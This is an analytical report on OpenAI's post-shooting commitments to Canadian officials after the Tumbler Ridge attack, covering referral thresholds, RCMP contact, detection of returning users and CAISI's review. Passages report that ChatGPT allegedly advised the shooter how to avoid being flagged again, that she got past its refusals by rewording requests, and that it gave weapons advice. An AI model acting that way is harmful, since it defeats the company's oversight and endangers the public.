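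The revised criteria are "more flexible" and let reviewers refer a user who has not mentioned a target, means or timing if there "may be potential risk of imminent violence". Mental health and behavioural experts help reviewers with difficult cases. OpenAI consulted law enforcement experts when it refined the criteria.

Suppose a user spends several days describing shootings but never mentions a real place, an available weapon or a date. A reviewer applying the old test would probably have closed the account without reporting the user. Under the revised test, the reviewer also has to judge whether the conversations as a whole suggest that violence is near, and can report the user if they do.

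The change makes sense because people can plan an attack where OpenAI cannot see it, as in the private messages that American prosecutors attribute to the shooter.

OpenAI kept the requirement that the danger be imminent. O'Leary wrote that the experts had helped the company refine how it decides when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk". The old standard, as Geist quotes it, had nearly the same wording, so the change was in what evidence could meet it. A user who seems dangerous in the long run but shows no sign of acting soon would apparently still not meet the standard.

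OpenAI's public wording about what happens once a case meets the standard became firmer. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), posted two months after the ban, OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" a case to police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026, the wording in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) was "we notify law enforcement". However, blog posts are not internal rules, and the difference may only be in the drafting.

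O'Leary did not explain what evidence can take the place of a stated plan, so reviewers and their expert advisers have more discretion than before. They may catch people the old test missed, but they may also report more people who were writing fiction or venting anger. O'Leary did not estimate how many more users OpenAI would refer.

### When OpenAI changed it

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with the experts "several months ago" and had changed its referral protocol "over the past several months". The letter came 16 days after the attack, so at least part of this work must have come before the attack and was not a response to it. She gave no separate date for the more flexible criteria.

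Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the outlet asked OpenAI exactly when it made the changes. OpenAI had not answered similar questions the day before, despite several requests.

The most natural reading is that the looser criteria were in force before 10 February. That would weaken the charge that OpenAI acted only under pressure from Ottawa. But it would also mean that, while the shooter was still alive, the company had adopted rules under which it would have reported her and did not review the account it had closed in June. O'Leary did not mention any re-examination of accounts that had not met the old criteria for reporting, and Solomon raised this gap with Altman the following week.

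Outsiders could not check her statement that OpenAI "would refer the account banned in June 2025" if the company discovered it today. BetaKit reported that day that OpenAI had not shown the shooter's conversations to the public or the federal government. Seven months later, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

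Hindsight is also a problem, because warning signs in those conversations are easier to see once the reader knows about the attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account "with the benefit of our continued learnings", which leaves open how much of the difference comes from the new criteria and how much from knowing about the attack. The letter doesn't include a better test, which would give reviewers a mix of old cases, most of them harmless, without telling them the outcomes, and count how many they referred under each set of rules.

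### What was new on referrals and police contacts

OpenAI's new promise on referrals was to work with the Canadian government and experts to further strengthen the criteria, "based on the Tumbler Ridge tragedy and the Canadian context". Solomon had used the phrase "Canadian context" after the 24 February meeting. Neither he nor O'Leary explained how it would change a reviewer's decision. It could cover Canadian privacy law, or the difficulty of getting help to a remote town.

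OpenAI also made a vague promise about openness. O'Leary listed "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement" as part of the company's work with Canada, along with further analysis of how it assesses risk. This could mean that OpenAI would publish information about its referrals, or only that it would discuss doing so. It would not be difficult for OpenAI to add a count of police referrals by country to its *Trust & transparency* page, which already lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026, and 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation.

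The direct contacts with Canadian police were entirely new, and the ministers had asked for them. They were meant to get information to the authorities "expeditiously" once OpenAI had decided to make a referral. They would have made no difference in June 2025, because the company decided against a referral.

O'Leary referred to "Canadian law enforcement authorities" without naming a force. The RCMP was the obvious choice for Tumbler Ridge, but Ontario and Quebec have their own provincial police, and most large cities have municipal forces. A single national contact would still have to pass an urgent report to the right local officers, and the letter does not cover that step.

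### Local help for users in distress

The third commitment covers what ChatGPT does during a conversation. O'Leary wrote that the company's models should respond with "an emphasis on de-escalation and user safety" when a user is in distress or trying to do something the rules prohibit. OpenAI specifically promised only to "expand on" its existing practice of directing people to help, so that users whose location it knows would see services for their own country or region, such as a local helpline.

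OpenAI had already planned to do much of this. In August 2025 the company trained ChatGPT to send Americans who expressed suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line and British users to the Samaritans. Users elsewhere got the address of an international directory of helplines. OpenAI wrote then that it had begun adding local resources in the United States and Europe and intended to expand to other markets, presumably including Canada. In the letter, OpenAI made this intention a promise to the Canadian government and extended it beyond suicide to users who might be a danger to others.

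A helpline may help someone who is in despair as well as angry, but it is a weak safeguard against someone who has decided to attack and doesn't want help. According to the August post, ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation goes on. The letter doesn't mention this problem. It is not known whether the posts that led to the June ban formed one long conversation, but if this weakness played a part, a better list of local services would not fix it.

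Later reporting made the omission look more serious. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, wrote that the journalist who published the alleged conversations had learned that the chatbot helped the shooter get around its own safeguards. In February, only OpenAI and the police could have known whether OpenAI needed to make a separate commitment about the model's answers.

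### The second account

OpenAI's last commitment concerned people who return after a ban, and OpenAI disclosed the shooter's second account alongside it. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI already had a system to detect people who lose an account for violent activities and then try to open another. But OpenAI found the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

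So the system failed in a case it was designed for, and a police announcement exposed the failure. One miss does not show how often the system fails. OpenAI may have caught many other returning users, and no company can expect to stop them all. But O'Leary gave no figures for successes or failures, so there is no basis for treating this account as a rare exception.

The letter also lacks basic facts about the shooter's second account. News organisations, including CFJC Today in *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026), reported that the shooter had used it to evade the ban. O'Leary wrote only that the shooter "had used" a second account. She did not say when it was opened or last used, or whether its conversations were violent.

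People suing OpenAI over the shooting allege that the shooter used a second ChatGPT account to continue planning scenarios involving gun violence, including a mass-casualty attack, according to Courthouse News. The lawsuits also allege that she opened the account soon after losing her first, and the plaintiffs object to OpenAI calling its action a "ban" when she could carry on using ChatGPT, Futurism reports. These claims have not been tested in court.

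If these claims are true, OpenAI failed to recognise a returning user, and its automated detection of violent content either did not flag the new conversations or flagged them but no action followed. Some of those conversations could have taken place after the company loosened its referral criteria, when reviewers would have had more freedom to report them.

OpenAI's commitment covers both kinds of failure, though the company does not admit to the second. OpenAI promised to strengthen its detection of returning users, prioritizing the highest-risk offenders. It also promised to assess "periodically" the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence. These are easy to confuse with the threshold for going to police, but they apply earlier. They determine which conversations a human reviewer sees, so a better test for police referral cannot help with a conversation that was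 never flagged.

OpenAI had dealt with the shooter in June by banning her from ChatGPT. If she soon regained access through her second account, the ban did little to restrain her, and without a referral nobody outside the company knew there was anything to watch for. Eby said the discovery of the second account raised even more questions, which he hoped an investigation would answer.

### Solomon's statement of 27 February

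Solomon's office spent a day reviewing the letter before he responded on the Friday. He acknowledged "the new commitments" and noted OpenAI's willingness to strengthen its referral protocols, set up contacts with Canadian authorities and improve its safeguards. But he said "we have not yet seen a detailed plan" for how the commitments "will be implemented in practice", according to the Lethbridge Herald's *Solomon to meet OpenAI CEO Altman in wake of mass killings* (2026).

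Three days earlier, the minister had complained that OpenAI presented "no substantial new safety measures". By Friday he had a written offer, and he objected that he could not tell how or when OpenAI would carry it out. He did not repeat his earlier complaint, which the letter had at least partly met.

The minister also said Canadians deserved to know "how human review decisions are made" and how OpenAI applies its thresholds and balances privacy with public safety, according to Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI's changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). He wanted to know whether reviewers properly considered Canadian circumstances, and said decisions affecting Canadians must reflect "Canadian laws, Canadian standards, and Canadian expertise".

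Most of these were questions about how OpenAI already worked, and Solomon had been asking them since he announced the summons. The letter answered them only in outline. It did not specify who makes the final decision on a referral or what happens when reviewers disagree. The ministers had raised the subject of young people at the meeting, but O'Leary offered only to help the government and industry develop best practices that would include "unique considerations for youth".

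Solomon said he would take all this up with Altman the following week, to make sure OpenAI turned its commitments into "concrete action". He also planned to meet other AI companies and seek a consistent approach to reporting, local co-ordination and protecting young people. He would consult his cabinet colleagues on "additional options".

### The letter against the complaint

The table compares what OpenAI newly promised on 26 February with the details one would expect in a plan.

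| Commitment | What was new | Deadline | Measure of success | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral criteria | Further work with the Canadian government and experts; some form of transparency | None | None | Government and experts would contribute, with no stated right to see cases |
| Direct police contacts | The whole commitment | None | None | None promised, though police would know if a contact existed |
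| Local support | Services specific to the user's country or region | None | None | None |
| Detecting people who return | Stronger detection, priority for the highest-risk offenders, periodic review of automated thresholds | None; no interval for the reviews | None | None |

The closest thing to a deadline is O'Leary's description of the commitments as "immediate steps". That is reasonable for appointing a police contact, which a company could do in a day or two. It fits poorly with the promise to "continue strengthening" criteria, which OpenAI could claim to be keeping for years whatever the result.

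OpenAI could at least have set a date for delivering a full plan to change its detection systems. It had only two days after the meeting, too little time for most companies to produce such a plan, and O'Leary called the commitments "only the first step".

Some details are arguably better kept out of a public letter. Explaining precisely how OpenAI recognises banned users would help them avoid detection, and publishing a list of warning signs might teach dangerous users what to leave out. But OpenAI could have published dates, and the number of returning users it had caught and missed, without these risks. It could also have given the minister the sensitive details in confidence. He complained that he had not seen a plan, which suggests that it had not done so.

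Even with a better letter, the government would have had difficulty checking from Canada whether OpenAI kept its promises. OpenAI had no Canadian office at the time, and the federal privacy commissioner has said that the lack of a local office makes foreign technology companies hard to investigate, as Global News noted. Without an agreed right of access to records, the government would have had to rely on the company's own reports.

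Solomon's new demand was as open-ended as the ministers' earlier one. He did not say what the plan should contain or set a date for it. To hold OpenAI to its word, he might have asked for the date the criteria changed, the names of the police forces it would contact, and regular figures on referrals from Canada.

Eby called the commitments "cold comfort for the people of Tumbler Ridge" and said that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no consequences for failing to meet them. An implementation plan would not resolve that objection. He wanted a national threshold, with consequences for companies that did not report. By the Friday he had softened a little, crediting OpenAI for coming forward after the attack, but he still called its failure to do so earlier a "colossal, horrific mistake".

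CIPPIC, an internet law clinic at the University of Ottawa, makes the same criticism of the system in general, saying that companies decide for themselves whether to report and face no enforceable consequences when they get it wrong. OpenAI's letter didn't change this. The company offered to listen to Canadian experts and officials about its threshold, but it would still write the rule, apply it to its own users and judge whether it had applied it correctly.

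## What did Sam Altman agree to on 4 March?

By Solomon's account, Altman agreed to five things in a video call on 4 March. OpenAI would set up a direct contact with the RCMP, point users in distress to local services, review cases it had already flagged, consider how to involve Canadian experts, and write a report on its new detection systems. The first two were already in O'Leary's letter, while the review of old cases and the report were new. Solomon also decided to have CAISI examine OpenAI's model. He still did not get the detailed plan he had found missing five days earlier.

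### The call

Altman and Solomon spoke for half an hour that Wednesday afternoon, according to CBC's *OpenAI CEO expressed 'horror and responsibility' over ChatGPT's ties to Tumbler Ridge* (2026). Before the call, Global News' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman to meet AI minister, B.C. premier over safety changes* (2026) noted that Altman had not yet commented publicly on the shooting. Solomon issued a statement afterwards and gave an interview to CBC's Power & Politics. He said Altman had expressed "horror and responsibility in general for not flagging", and that this was why the company was making changes.

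OpenAI disclosed much less. A spokesperson told BetaKit by email that Altman and Solomon had discussed the steps the company was taking, including stronger referral criteria and systems that better "account for country and community context", both of which were already in the letter. The spokesperson did not specifically confirm the review of old cases, and OpenAI did not answer CBC's requests for comment.

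The evidence that Altman accepted the new terms is mostly Solomon's word. Solomon had some reason to make the call sound productive, because he had described the previous week's meeting as a disappointment. But he put the terms in writing the same day, and OpenAI did not dispute them in its replies to reporters.

### What was new

Solomon described the terms again while answering questions in the Senate on 14 April. His two accounts differ, and neither matches the letter exactly.

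| Subject | Letter, 26 February | Solomon's statement, 4 March | Solomon in the Senate, 14 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police contact | Direct contacts with Canadian police, no force named | Direct contact with the RCMP | Direct contact with the RCMP, because OpenAI's system had reported to the FBI |
| Local help for users in distress | Promised | Promised again | Not mentioned |
| Review of old cases | Not mentioned | "Previously flagged cases" | Flags from the past year |
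| Canadian experts | Would help to improve the referral criteria | OpenAI would "assess how" to include them in high-risk cases | OpenAI must have them if it is going to escalate a case |
| Detection of dangerous and returning users | Better systems promised | A full report on the new systems | Not mentioned |
| CAISI | Not mentioned | Solomon would ask it to examine OpenAI's model | OpenAI must let it assess the company's protocols |

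BetaKit wrote that Altman's commitments "appear to closely mirror" those in the letter. That is a fair description of the police contact and the local help, but it understates the review of old cases, which was the most useful commitment Solomon got.

### The review of old cases

O'Leary had acknowledged that OpenAI would report the shooter's account under its newer criteria. If OpenAI had missed one dangerous user under the old criteria, it might have missed others who could still be at large. According to Tumbler RidgeLines, Solomon asked the company to apply the new criteria to its old cases to find out whether it had missed "additional incidents", and to ensure it "promptly reported" them to the RCMP.

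Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that the request covered every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year, a period that included June 2025. Altman told Solomon that the work was already under way, but OpenAI would not comment on it to Osman.

The review would produce a countable result, unlike a promise to "continue strengthening" criteria. Finding many more cases to refer would show that the new threshold was a real change, while finding almost none would mean that either the change was small or the shooter's account was an unusual near miss. Solomon did not announce a completion date or say that OpenAI would publish the number of cases.

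How much OpenAI would have to review depends on what counts as flagged. Solomon told the Senate that "these companies" go through 2.5 billion messages a day. If automated systems flagged only one message in a million, that would be 2,500 a day, or more than 900,000 a year. OpenAI could greatly reduce that number by looking only at Canadian users, or only at accounts that had already reached a human reviewer. In his statement, Solomon did not say whether either limit would apply, although the promise to report to the RCMP suggests he had Canadian cases in mind.

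A test of imminent risk is also hard to apply to old cases. Someone who seemed close to violence in May 2025 may have calmed down, or had treatment, by the following March. Solomon wanted to know which cases OpenAI "would have" referred, which suggests judging each user as they appeared at the time. If so, police would receive some reports about dangers that had passed. That is probably acceptable for a single review, since an officer can check on someone and close the file, but OpenAI's own concern about needless police visits applies here too.

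The review also could not reach conversations that the automated systems had never flagged, which may include those on the shooter's second account.

### Would Canadian experts sit in the safety office?

The accounts differ most on what role Canadian experts would have. In his written statement, Solomon said OpenAI had committed to "assess how" it would include Canadian privacy, mental health and law enforcement experts when it identified and reviewed high-risk cases involving Canadians. CBC, which interviewed him the same day, reported that Altman had agreed to let Canadian experts into the company's "safety office", where staff assess threats and decide whether to inform police. In April, Solomon told senators that he had demanded Canadian experts "if they're going to escalate".

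Under the written version, OpenAI could study the idea, reject it as unworkable and still keep its word. In the CBC version, OpenAI had already agreed to admit the experts.

The written version is more reliable because ministers' offices choose such wording carefully, and Solomon had no obvious reason to understate his own achievement. The CBC version may reflect what he understood Altman to mean, or how he put it in a live interview.

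The kinds of expert also changed. The statement lists privacy, mental health and law enforcement experts, while CBC mentioned mental health and law, and Solomon told the Senate "mental health experts" and "legal experts". A former police officer might lean towards referring a doubtful case and a privacy specialist against it, so a panel without the privacy specialist would probably report more people.

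O'Leary had written that mental health and behavioural experts already helped OpenAI with difficult cases. Solomon wanted to add Canadian experts, who might know what a small detachment in northern British Columbia could do with a warning. One reason to study the idea before agreeing to it is that showing conversations to outside experts reduces users' privacy. Another is that an extra reviewer could delay the response in an urgent case.

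### What CAISI would examine

In the statement, Solomon said he would ask CAISI to examine "OpenAI's model" and give his office technical advice. He did not list this among the actions Altman had accepted. In the CBC interview, he said he had asked OpenAI to let CAISI's experts fully assess its new safety protocols. BetaKit understood him to mean that CAISI would examine the promised report.

The institute could test the model to learn how ChatGPT answers a user who describes a shooting, but it would have to see OpenAI's protocols, and preferably some real cases, to learn how reviewers choose which users to report. Solomon's complaint about the "black box" of OpenAI's threshold concerned the protocols, and by April he was describing the institute's task as examining them. The institute needed OpenAI's consent for either task.

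He also told senators that CAISI was already engaged with OpenAI and would report back "so we can decide what type of regulation would be best suited", according to the session transcript, the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### "Five important requests" and the FBI

Solomon appeared before the Senate's Committee of the Whole, where all senators can question a minister. Senator Arnot asked whether Canada would set enforceable standards or let organisations define their own. Solomon replied that he had been disappointed with OpenAI's self-regulation, demanded a meeting with Altman and made "five important requests".

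He then described only four, unless reporting to local police counts separately from the RCMP contact. He left out the local services and the written report, and included the CAISI assessment, which was separate from Altman's commitments in March. He was answering aloud under strict time limits, so the March statement is the better record. Still, it is odd that he didn't mention the written report, which was the closest thing to the plan he had wanted.

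Solomon's tone had also hardened by April. In March he wrote that he had "asked" for several actions and that Altman had agreed. In April he told senators "we demanded a number of things", and that OpenAI "had to" do them. He also said he had told the company at the March meeting to "protect our children or the hammer comes down", according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. But he had no more legal power over OpenAI in April than in February. The Next Web (2026) pointed out later in April that OpenAI had made its changes voluntarily and could reverse them at any time.

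The one new fact in Solomon's Senate answer was his statement that OpenAI's "self-regulated system reported to the FBI", the American federal police. He was explaining why he wanted a direct line to the RCMP, and seems to have meant that OpenAI's reports about Canadian users went first to the FBI and Canadian police had to get them from there.

Neither O'Leary's letter nor Solomon's March statement mentions the FBI, so the claim needs confirmation from OpenAI or the police. It is plausible because it would explain why a company that sometimes refers users to police had to ask the premier's office how to reach the RCMP. If it is right, a warning about someone in Tumbler Ridge would have passed through a foreign agency and the RCMP's channels before reaching the local detachment. Each step could delay the warning or lose the context that made the case look urgent.

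The routing played no part in June 2025, when OpenAI made no referral.

### Was this the missing plan?

On 27 February, Solomon complained that OpenAI had not shown how it would carry out its commitments or how its reviewers made decisions. The call produced some progress on carrying out the commitments. The police contact was now with a named force, the review of old cases had apparently begun, and OpenAI had to give the government a document. In his statement, Solomon called the terms "immediate actions to strengthen safety and accountability" and did not repeat his complaint.

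But the statement has no dates, and the promised report had a narrow subject, the systems OpenAI was developing to identify high-risk offenders and people who repeatedly break its rules. That could amount to a plan for detecting returning users, one of the letter's four commitments. Nothing in the description suggests the report would explain the referral threshold. The terms also did not address the ministers' February question about young people, although OpenAI updated its privacy policy that night to tell users about its age prediction and parental tools.

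Solomon's main question was still unanswered after the call. He told CBC that he wanted to know the nature of OpenAI's protocols and how they determine what represents an imminent threat (Depner, 2026, *Solomon tells OpenAI CEO Sam Altman that Tumbler Ridge deserves apology*). The half-hour call was too short to work out a plan, but they could have agreed on when OpenAI would deliver one. Solomon did not announce a date.

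The terms also covered only OpenAI. Solomon told the Senate that he had met Anthropic's senior leaders that morning and discussed how the company escalates cases, but he did not describe any commitments from it.

### The apology

Eby had demanded an apology from Altman before the call. Solomon said he "absolutely" supported the request and had told Altman that the people of Tumbler Ridge deserved one. When asked whether Altman would apologize, Solomon said that Altman "will tell the premier what he's going to tell him".

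On 3 March British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, announced an inquest that would consider the role of AI. Sharma, the attorney general, said she hoped OpenAI would take part and share what it knew. She expected Eby to use his own conversation with Altman to find out whether the company could have prevented the shootings.

That conversation was a conference call on the afternoon of 5 March that also included O'Leary and Darryl Krakowka, the mayor of Tumbler Ridge. Eby described it as "tough". He said Altman was prepared to apologise, and that everyone on the call recognised an apology was "nowhere near sufficient" but "completely necessary", according to CTV News' *OpenAI CEO agreed to apologize to Tumbler Ridge, says B.C. premier*.

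Eby also wanted a federal duty to report, and OpenAI agreed to help develop recommendations for one. Eby said the company would make sure the rules "would be effective" and "could actually be implemented". OpenAI confirmed both commitments that evening, but it had not confirmed the review Solomon announced the day before.

This went further than anything in Solomon's statement, because OpenAI had agreed to help design an obligation for itself. It had not agreed to any particular threshold, and it could use its role in writing the rule to argue for a lenient one. Eby seemed aware of this problem. He credited Altman for taking the call and said a review by his staff had found that OpenAI had better reporting standards than similar companies operating in Canada. But he thought even those standards were insufficient, because "that option to not report could be taken again."

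The apology took another seven weeks. On 23 April, Krakowka said at a press conference with Eby that he did not know when it would come. Altman's letter is dated the same day, and the local news site Tumbler RidgeLines published it the next day in *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

Altman wrote that he had agreed with the mayor and the premier on a public apology, but that they also wanted to give the town time to grieve. That is a reasonable explanation for some delay, but Krakowka's remark suggests that the mayor had no part in choosing the date.

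In the letter, Altman wrote, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the account banned in June. He did not explain why the company had decided against doing so, or mention the second account or what ChatGPT had told the shooter. He renewed his promise to work with "all levels of government" but did not refer to the terms of 4 March or to a duty to report. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* that a spokesperson declined to add anything.

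Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Five months later his government sued OpenAI in California, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Altman had apologised for not making that call but had not conceded that it would have stopped the shooting.

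## Have the promises been kept?

By December 2026, OpenAI had clearly kept only one of the promises it made after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Altman's apology to the town. For the others, the public has only statements from OpenAI or Solomon, or no information. This does not show that OpenAI broke them, because a company can appoint a police contact or change its reviewers' instructions without announcing it, and some of the work was for the minister's office rather than the public. None of the promises had a deadline, so it is hard to call any of them late.

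In the table, "partly done" means someone involved has said the work started or made progress. "Nothing public" means there is no public sign either way.

| Promise | Status, December 2026 | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apology to Tumbler Ridge | Done | Altman's letter of 23 April |
| Better detection of banned users who return | Partly done | OpenAI says it has improved detection, without figures |
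| Review of previously flagged cases | Partly done | Altman told Solomon in March that it had begun; no results |
| Access for CAISI | Partly done | Solomon said on 30 April that the two sides were still settling its scope; no findings |
| Direct contact with the RCMP | Nothing public | Listed by Solomon in April as a demand |
| Report on new detection systems | Nothing public | None |
| Canadian experts in high-risk cases | Nothing public | Listed by Solomon in April as a demand |
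| Local services for users in distress | Nothing public | None |
| Work with Canada on the referral criteria | Nothing public | None |
| Transparency about referrals to police | Nothing public | OpenAI's transparency page has no count by country |

### The police contact and the review of old cases

The promise to set up a direct contact with the RCMP should have been the easiest to keep. The contact probably exists, because OpenAI and the RCMP have dealt with each other since February, but apparently neither has confirmed it. In September, RCMP spokesman Staff Sergeant Kris Clark said that all companies that received requests in the shooting investigation had complied, according to paNOW's *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026).

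Clark, though, was describing cases in which his investigators knew what crime had taken place and used "all available legal processes" to get records from companies. The promised contact is for cases in which the police know nothing and OpenAI has to call them, and a company that answers requests well may still be slow to do that.

The review of old cases matters more, because it could have found people who were still dangerous. In March, Osman reported Altman's assurance that the review had begun. Six weeks later, according to the Senate of Canada's transcript, Solomon listed the review among his demands but did not say how many cases OpenAI had reassessed or whether it had found any to report.

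Nine months after the call, no one has published how many accounts OpenAI reviewed or referred to the RCMP, or announced that the review is finished. OpenAI must know how many it reviewed, and the RCMP should know how many were referred. Police may have good reasons not to discuss individual cases, particularly if officers are still watching someone, but a national total would not identify anyone, and Solomon could have asked for one.

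O'Leary's February letter also offered "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", but the public has seen no sign of it. If she meant regular figures, OpenAI has not published them on its transparency page, which covers the first half of 2026. It may have kept the promise if she meant telling the government in private.

Her letter also committed OpenAI to work with Canada on the referral criteria and to engage with federal and provincial governments "in the months ahead". Ottawa has not described any resulting change to the criteria. By September, a lawsuit was under way between British Columbia and OpenAI.

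### Experts, local services and the promised report

OpenAI had agreed only to "assess how" it might include Canadian experts in high-risk cases, so it could have kept that promise and still decided against including them. It has apparently not named any experts or said when they would start. In the Senate, Solomon described what he had demanded rather than what OpenAI had done.

Outsiders could check the promise of local help. A researcher in Canada could describe different kinds of distress to ChatGPT and record which services it recommends. The test should ideally include long conversations as well as short ones, because OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. No such test seems to be public. The shooter's reported conversations can't show whether OpenAI has kept the promise, because they ended before OpenAI made it.

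OpenAI was to write a report on new detection systems for the government, and BetaKit understood in March that CAISI would then examine it. In April, Solomon said CAISI was working on a separate report about OpenAI. Neither report appears to be public. If CAISI based its report on OpenAI's, OpenAI must have delivered something by then, but Solomon did not mention receiving it when he told senators what he had requested.

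OpenAI does say it has acted on the subject the report was to cover. By September it had said it had strengthened its safeguards, including its detection of repeat policy violators, according to Vennavally-Rao. This is progress on the promise most directly connected to the shooter's second account. But the earlier system missed the shooter, and without figures, OpenAI's statement that the system is now better gives the public little reason to be more confident in it.

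### What happened to CAISI's examination

Solomon's public statements about CAISI's access to OpenAI became less definite over the course of April.

On Friday 10 April, the minister told the Liberal Party's convention in Montreal that the AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols". He said the institute was working on a report and that "we will get accountability". He was discussing the planned online harms bill at the time (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*).

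On Tuesday 14 April, he told the Senate that CAISI was looking closely at OpenAI's systems on his instructions. He said he would respond "when I get the assessment", because "we have to get good information to make good law". In the same answer he said that OpenAI would "have to open up the door" to the institute, although the company had already given it full access.

On 30 April, Solomon told reporters that the institute was still settling what OpenAI would give it. He indicated that the talks covered sensitive information about algorithms. Asked how far they had got, he said they were "probably a little beyond negotiating the info", Lethbridge News Now reported.

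The first and last statements cannot both be right if "all" meant everything the institute needed. OpenAI may have handed over its written rules for reviewers early in the month and then objected to explaining how its automated systems choose which conversations to flag, which would fit Solomon's mention of algorithms. Or the company may have agreed in principle to give access, and Solomon may have described the agreement as if CAISI already had the material. In either case, the 30 April account is more believable because it is more detailed and less flattering to Solomon.

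OpenAI had some reason to negotiate, since a leak would help dangerous users and competitors. But CAISI had no legal power to compel disclosure, so the company could decide how much the institute saw. Under a narrow agreement, the institute could get the written rules but no sample of real decisions, and so be unable to judge whether reviewers follow the rules.

The institute also had little obvious experience of this kind of work. Its projects were mostly technical studies, including international tests of AI models in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, according to a 2025 briefing note from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Examining OpenAI's referrals is closer to an audit, which involves checking how employees handled difficult cases, whether they were consistent, and who could overrule them. CAISI could have brought in people with police or clinical experience, but Solomon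 did not say that it had.

Little is known about what followed. In July 2026, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's web page *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* listed one blog post and nothing about OpenAI. The post, dated 8 July, was about what information evaluators of AI systems should share. No finding about OpenAI appears to have become public since then.

CAISI may have finished its work without publishing it, since Solomon had asked it for technical advice to his office and governments often keep such advice confidential. But he had also promised accountability and said he would respond to the assessment, and there is no public sign of a response.

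On 30 April Solomon said the government had to "first see what's in there before we can regulate". Six weeks later it introduced Bill C-34, which would place duties on chatbot companies. Either the institute's advice had reached ministers by then, or they decided they could legislate without it. Legislating without it would be defensible, since a legal duty can apply to every company without depending on one company's internal rules, but it would mean that Solomon's stated reason for waiting no longer held.

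### What the September disclosures revealed about Ottawa's knowledge

On 24 September, Mother Jones published an article by Mark Follman, its national affairs editor, that gave the first public description of what was in the shooter's two ChatGPT accounts. Follman told CTV News that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoken to several people with knowledge of the matter. He described the contents as "far more extensive and disturbing" than the public had known. They included long violent fantasies and discussions of weapons. ChatGPT sometimes refused to take part, but Follman said the shooter got around the refusals by repeating or slightly changing requests.

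The article does not describe its sources, and a journalist who has seen only part of a long record will naturally report the most alarming part. OpenAI did not immediately respond to The Canadian Press about it. Two months later, another media report alleged that ChatGPT had also given the shooter advice about weapons accessories (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). That report may draw on the same material, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

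According to Mother Jones, OpenAI banned the first account over discussions of an attack on a famous, real shopping mall. If the report is right, those discussions did include a target. In February, O'Leary had justified the newer criteria to ministers by pointing out that a user might not mention a target, means or timing. She did not say that this user had left out all three, but a reader could easily have taken her to mean that.

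OpenAI could still have been truthful in saying that it saw no "credible and imminent planning". A famous mall is a common setting for violent fantasy, and a reviewer might have seen no sign that the user meant to go there or had a time in mind. But ministers who knew about the mall could have asked why naming a real place was not enough to meet the threshold, which is a much better question than how the threshold worked in general.

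Solomon's office said the next day that he had not known of the specific conversations, Karadeglija reported. This suggests that OpenAI had still not shown them to him more than six months after his call with Altman, although the statement does not rule out that he had heard a general summary.

This does not show that OpenAI hid the conversations from Solomon. He had said in February that he was not asking for them, because of the criminal investigation. OpenAI said it had given the second account to police, and the RCMP had no complaint about its compliance. Police do not normally pass evidence to politicians.

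The statement does show how limited the government's own inquiry was. The minister spent months pressing the company about its threshold without knowing what was in the conversations that had fallen below it. OpenAI said it would now refer the first account, but he could not judge whether that was a large improvement or an obvious correction. Despite its examination, CAISI either had not seen the conversations or had not told him about them.

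Provincial officials were no better informed. Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, called the reported details "shocking" and worse than she had ever imagined. She said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with her government and might have refused Ottawa too.

### Did OpenAI ever flag the second account?

Follman told CTV that OpenAI had declined to answer any of his questions over several months, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account. "If not, why not?" he asked. "And if it was flagged, what was done about it?"

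He also reported that the shooter used the second account to tell ChatGPT what had happened to the first. The chatbot reportedly explained why OpenAI had flagged the earlier material and advised her how to avoid being flagged again. Returning users are often hard to detect because they can change their email address or use another device, but if the report is accurate, this user announced her return in the conversation itself. A system that searched conversations for people describing their own bans might have found her without any other clue, although it would also pick up users complaining about mistaken bans.

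The shooter also reportedly used ChatGPT on the day of the attack. O'Leary's letter implies that OpenAI had begun loosening its referral criteria before then. So if the company's systems flagged the second account in its last weeks, reviewers may have judged it under rules close to the current ones. That would damage OpenAI much more than the June 2025 decision, because the company could not blame an old threshold.

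If the systems never flagged the account, the fault lies earlier, in detection. The review of old cases would also miss other users who learned to avoid detection in the same way, however carefully the company applied its new criteria.

OpenAI has not changed its public position in response to these questions. It has pointed to its stronger safeguards and repeated that it would refer the first account today, but this does not address the second account. OpenAI understandably says little to reporters, since anything it says could become evidence in the lawsuits against it. That is a weaker reason for not telling the minister, since it could have given him a yes-or-no answer in confidence. It is not publicly known whether he has asked.

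### Solomon's meetings with other AI companies

In February, Solomon promised to seek a consistent approach from other AI companies operating in Canada, and he named Google, Meta and Anthropic, according to *Minister to grill more AI companies over safety protocols* (Osman, 2026).

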